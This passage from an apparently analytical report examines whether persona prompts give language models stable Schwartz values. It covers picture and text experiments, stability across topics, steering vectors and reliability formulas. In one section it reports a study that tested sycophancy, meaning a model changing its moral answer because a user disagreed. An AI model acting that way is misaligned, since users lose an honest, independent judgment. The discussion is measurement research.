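| Average | 60.0 | 75.4 | 78.6 | 95.4 |

Li and colleagues don't compare these profiles with each other, so the correlations and errors below were calculated for this report from their printed scores. Claude's two profiles correlate at about −0.22. Power was its second-lowest value in the main table and its highest in the appendix.

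Some of this is sampling error. With 50 pictures, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points for a score of 50% and 4.2 for a score of 90%. The score for power rose by 40 points, but Claude's average also rose by 15, which leaves a difference of 25 points, about three times its standard error. Chance would seldom produce a change that large, even in whichever of the ten values changed most. However, this calculation assumes that the pictures are independent, which may not be true of pictures found with the same keyword.

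The correlation itself is much less certain. With only ten values, its 95% interval runs from about −0.75 to 0.48. Random error also puts a ceiling on the correlation, as it did in the age study, and here it affects both profiles. The variance of Claude's ten scores is 124.4 in the main table, of which sampling should account for about 45.8. In the appendix the figures are 61.4 and 36.0. The ceiling is therefore

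$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{45.8}{124.4}\right)\left(1-\frac{36.0}{61.4}\right)}\approx 0.51$$

This is just above the top of the interval, so Claude's two profiles are weak evidence against one fixed order of values.

The correlation for GPT-4o, about −0.19, means very little because all its appendix scores lie between 90 and 100, and sampling alone would produce most of their variance (8.6 out of 9.8).

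The two runs used different pictures, and the question may have been worded differently. The developer may also have updated the model in between. None of these changes would matter much if the profile described a robust trait. The version of the paper that asked whether screenshots were interesting gives another profile for each model. Claude's lowest value there is power, which is consistent with the main table in this version. But GPT-4o's lowest value is achievement in that version, stimulation in this version's main table and security in the appendix.

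Poor labels probably don't explain Claude's 40-point jump. Three annotators who knew Schwartz's theory judged whether each of 50 screenshots per value reflected its assigned value. They agreed with the label 90.6% of the time on average, 87% for power and 83% for benevolence. The question named the value, which may have made them more likely to agree, but labels that people mostly accept can't easily account for a change that large. More likely, the two sets of power pictures differed in appeal for reasons unrelated to power.

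### The same pictures as text

The appendix also gives the full results of the side experiment in which each model answered from the other two models' descriptions as well as its own. The table shows the average over the ten values.

| Model answering | Pictures | GPT-4o's descriptions | Gemini's descriptions | Claude's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.4 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.0 | 81.2 | 92.6 | 98.4 |
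| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.4 | 95.2 | 90.0 | 97.8 |

The text-only Gemini liked 81% of the screenshots when it read GPT-4o's descriptions and 98% when it read Claude's. All three models rated Claude's descriptions highest on average, so the writing itself seems to have made the content more appealing.

The order of the values changed too. Achievement was Gemini's lowest value from pictures (44) and its second highest from its own descriptions (98). The two profiles correlate at about −0.19, although small differences decide the order when nearly every score is above 85.

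Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's similar scores across formats show that it can combine visual and textual information. But GPT-4o's high scores could equally explain the similarity, because a model that answers yes to almost everything will get similar scores in any format.

One model should describe each picture once, without a persona, and the researcher should use that description both with and without the persona prompt. If the pet-owner prompt raises the yes-rate for a photograph of a nurse helping an old man and also for a sentence describing it, the effect doesn't depend on the lighting or the man's face. If the prompt raises the yes-rate only for the photograph, the result is harder to interpret, because the sentence might have left out whatever in the picture caused the effect.

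### Stability across conversations

Evidence on the remaining tests comes from text-only models. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) measured whether a persona's values stay the same when the topic changes. They told 21 language models to play 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction or 50 real people, and had a second copy of each model act as a human user. The user's opening message set the topic, which was grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three messages, the model answered a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. The researchers asked each item separately after the same conversation, so no answer could influence another.

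Psychologists measure stability in two ways, and an invented example shows how they differ. Its numbers are percentage-point changes in the yes-rate from the no-persona baseline.

| Persona | First set: benevolence | First set: power | Second set: benevolence | Second set: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet owner | +14 | −6 | +4 | −3 |
| Schoolteacher | +9 | −8 | +7 | −9 |
| Dealmaker | −5 | +12 | −2 | +8 |

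A persona has ipsative stability if its values stay in the same order from one set to the other. The pet owner leans towards benevolence over power in both sets, so its order of those two values is stable. Rank-order stability means that the personas stay in the same order on a single value. Their order on benevolence changes, because the pet owner has the largest shift in the first set and the schoolteacher has the largest in the second.

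Kovač and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of topics and averaged it over the ten values:

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{v=1}^{10}\;\frac{1}{10}\sum_{a<b} r_v(a,b)$$

Here $v$ is the value, and $a$ and $b$ are two of the five topics, which form ten pairs. With the Tolkien characters, the most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, reached 0.43. Qwen-72B reached 0.24, and two versions of GPT-3.5 reached 0.20 and 0.15. With the real people, the best result was 0.50. Longer conversations lowered stability further.

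A chat about chess or grammar, which has nothing to do with values, was thus enough to reorder the characters substantially. This result could overstate the instability, because the models sampled their replies at random, which lowers every correlation, and a tiny change swaps two characters with nearly the same score. The models are also old, and newer ones may well hold a role better. On the other hand, Gandalf is a far more detailed persona than a pet owner with a job in a bank, since the models' training data presumably included a great deal about him.

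Without a persona, Mixtral's ipsative stability was 0.84 and Qwen-72B's was 0.73. These figures measure something different from the figures with personas, so the comparison doesn't show that personas halved stability. A model can rank benevolence above power in every conversation simply because most people do.

### Coherence within one session

A persona might also be stable in a weaker sense, if its answers are consistent with one another within a session. Rozen and colleagues tested this with the 57-item questionnaire, and the result depended heavily on the prompt.

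With no persona, the models' answers varied little from run to run but were inconsistent across items that measured the same value. GPT-4 also ranked the 19 values differently from people, putting obeying rules first (people put it 16th) and caring for people close to oneself 18th (people put it first).

When the prompt named one value, the correlation between the models' map of values and the human map was 0.87 to 0.95. The scores for the other values fell off smoothly with distance around Schwartz's circle, roughly as

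$$s(\theta)\approx a+b\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the named value and the value that an item measures. Five of the six models followed this pattern.

The map is good evidence that one sentence can organise a whole set of answers. But it combines runs with different values in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether a persona would give the same profile if tested again. The existing data could help answer that, since 300 runs split among 19 values should give about 16 runs per value.

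Showing all 57 items at once may not have mattered much, since the results didn't differ significantly when Rozen and colleagues gave the Llama models one item at a time.

### What a model reports and what it does

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 text models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questionnaires covered five broad personality traits and self-regulation. The behavioural measures included a card game about risk, a test of social bias, a comparison of the model's confidence with its accuracy, and a test of sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion). In the sycophancy test, the model answered a moral dilemma on its own, then saw the same dilemma with a user who disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. They ran every test 27 times, with three repeats for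 each combination of three general prompts and three temperatures.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that human studies predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The self-reports were fairly steady, and training models to follow instructions had reduced the variability of their personality scores by 40%. Steady questionnaire scores were therefore almost useless for predicting how these models would behave.

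Personas showed the same split between self-reports and behavior. A prompt for an agreeable persona strongly raised self-reported agreeableness (regression coefficient 3.95, $p<0.001$) but had no detectable effect on sycophancy (0.03, $p=0.67$). The coefficients measure effects on different outcomes, so their sizes aren't comparable. This one missing effect doesn't prove that the persona was superficial. Although agreeable people tend to conform more, a model could reasonably play a friendly character who keeps to her moral judgment.

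The largest models did somewhat better. For Qwen3-235B, 82% of the links were in the same direction as in humans, which is clearly above chance. The figures for GPT-4o (68%) and Claude (64%) were not clearly above chance. Self-reports may become more informative as models improve, but someone would have to check this for each model.

A training experiment gives some evidence that a model's ratings of value statements are connected to its judgments. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) had three text models rate 594 statements about values. They then trained a copy of each model to give the lowest rating to statements about one value and keep its old ratings for the rest. They trained a control copy the same way, but with no ratings changed. Both copies then judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

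For each post, GPT-4o had predicted the verdict that someone who cared less about the value would give. The researchers measured how far the probabilities moved towards that verdict, giving half credit for a move to "neutral".

| Value lowered in training | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
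| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |

Most values carried over from the ratings to the verdicts, but conformity did not in any of the three models, and benevolence had only a slight effect on Falcon3. Nie and colleagues note that the transfer depended on both the model and the value. Unlike a persona prompt, training changes the model itself. The verdicts on strangers' quarrels were also judgments rather than actions.

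Prompts alone had less effect in *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory* (Lekkerkerker, 2026), a small bachelor's thesis study. It gave three very small text models 64 moral profiles and compared what they endorsed with the actions they picked in 616 scenarios. Contradictions fell under 13 of the profiles for Llama, 16 for Gemma and 45 for Qwen. Qwen had the most room to improve because it started with contradictions in 480 of the scenarios.

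An action test for pictures could follow Wang and colleagues' design for text, in which a model names a task and then has to do it. The pet owner persona would choose which of two pictures to write a long caption for, then write it. If the persona says it is interested in the nurse but keeps choosing the sports car, its stated interest is a poor guide to its choices.

### Values with and without a prompt

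Internal activity offers some clues to why prompted values might not last. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* calls the values that text models express without a value prompt intrinsic, and those that they express with one prompted. The researchers collected replies to 26,334 real user queries under each condition, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed a given value. They then subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other:

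$$v=\bar a_{\text{expressed}}-\bar a_{\text{not expressed}}$$

Adding the resulting vector $v$ to a model's activations makes the model express the value more. It is useful to compare the effect each vector still has after the researchers remove the part that points in the same direction as the other vector. These are the effects in Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over ten values and five languages.

| Vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
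|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Removing the overlap between the two vectors weakens both, so prompted values are not entirely separate from the model's unprompted ones. The overlapping parts for the ten values also roughly follow the pattern of Schwartz's circle.

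Without its overlap with the intrinsic vector, the prompted vector keeps most of its effect on the questionnaire but much less of its effect on free-form answers. What the prompt adds may therefore matter most when the model answers a questionnaire. This fits the study's finding that the difference between the two vectors is similar for all ten values (an average cosine similarity of 0.48) and that this common direction strengthens compliance with instructions. A persona that worked mainly through this direction would lose its effect when the instruction was removed. The experiments used value prompts, though, and a biography might work differently.

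Intrinsic values, by contrast, are available in every session because they come from the model's training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue that these values form a stable core. They gave each of 106 text models 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios and placed the answers in a ten-value space alongside those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. Most models' answers formed compact clusters at the edge of the human range or outside it. Answers varied from query to query ("swing") but stayed around the same centre ("rigidity").

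If a model's values have a fixed core, a persona prompt can change them only within limits. Zhang and colleagues also varied the situation in the prompt, for instance by adding economic hardship or pressure from social norms. Power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most, while benevolence and universalism hardly shifted. If the same holds for pictures, a pet-owner prompt may change answers to pictures about power more easily than answers to pictures about benevolence.

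The evidence for the core is weaker than its scale suggests. The examples of swinging and rigid answers come from predicting emojis, which has little to do with values. The spread of answers also ranged from 0.065 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the core is much less consistent in some models than in others. The study's average human ranks power second, but people in most research with Schwartz's questionnaires rank it near the bottom, so the study's scores may not measure quite the same values.

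That could explain why stimulation is GPT-4o's leading value in this study but its lowest in Value-Spectrum's main table. A general trait should not go from first to last when the researcher switches from survey questions to screenshots, but the scoring methods differ so much that the contrast is only weak evidence against one.

### A persona as a conditional disposition

One can object that most of these tests are too demanding. Glass is fragile even when nothing is hitting it, because fragility means that it would break if struck. A judge may be strict in court and indulgent at home, and nobody concludes that her strictness is fake. A persona could be the same kind of disposition. This model leans towards benevolence whenever it receives the pet-owner text.

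The claim that a short session reveals a stable persona is reasonable, and it fits the definition of a preference as a consistent tendency under stated conditions. Some of the evidence supports it. Rozen and colleagues found an orderly pattern around the circle of values, and Gilg and colleagues' probes detected preference information that several personas share. Zhang and colleagues could predict much of the variation in their models' answers from the situation in the prompt and whether the model reasoned before answering.

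A short session reveals a stable persona only if the preference it measures recurs in fresh sessions, with new pictures of the same values and with reworded versions of the same biography. The preference should also distinguish the pet-owner persona from other personas. It doesn't need to persist after the researcher deletes the persona text.

A single figure can summarise these requirements. Suppose a researcher measures the benevolence shift of 20 personas on $k$ separate sets of pictures, with a new session and a new paraphrase for each set. The share of the variation that belongs to the personas is

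$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{P}}{\sigma^2_{P}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{C}+\sigma^2_{E}}{k}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_P$ is the variance of the personas' true shifts, $\sigma^2_C$ is how much each persona's shift changes with the pictures and wording, and $\sigma^2_E$ is random error. $G$ is also the expected correlation between the study's results and those of a full repeat with new material.

In an invented example, the true shifts have a standard deviation of 8 points, and changes of material add a standard deviation of 4. With 50 pictures in a set, and answers that switch on 24% of them, the error variance is about 48. One set then gives

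$$G=\frac{64}{64+16+48}=0.50$$

and four sets give $64/(64+16)=0.80$. The study with four sets would need about 4,200 answers, including the baseline, which is cheap for a model. If changes of material added 16 points instead of 4, four sets would give a $G$ of only 0.46, and the researcher would have to conclude that the lean belongs to particular pictures and phrasings more than to the persona.

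A high $G$ would show that the model's stated interest leans consistently one way. The caption test would then show whether this lean also affects its choices. To test how much the lean depends on the text being recent, the researcher could give the persona biography once, let the model talk about chess for 20 messages, and then show the pictures. If the lean has faded but returns as soon as the researcher repeats the biography, the disposition is a property of the model and the text combined.
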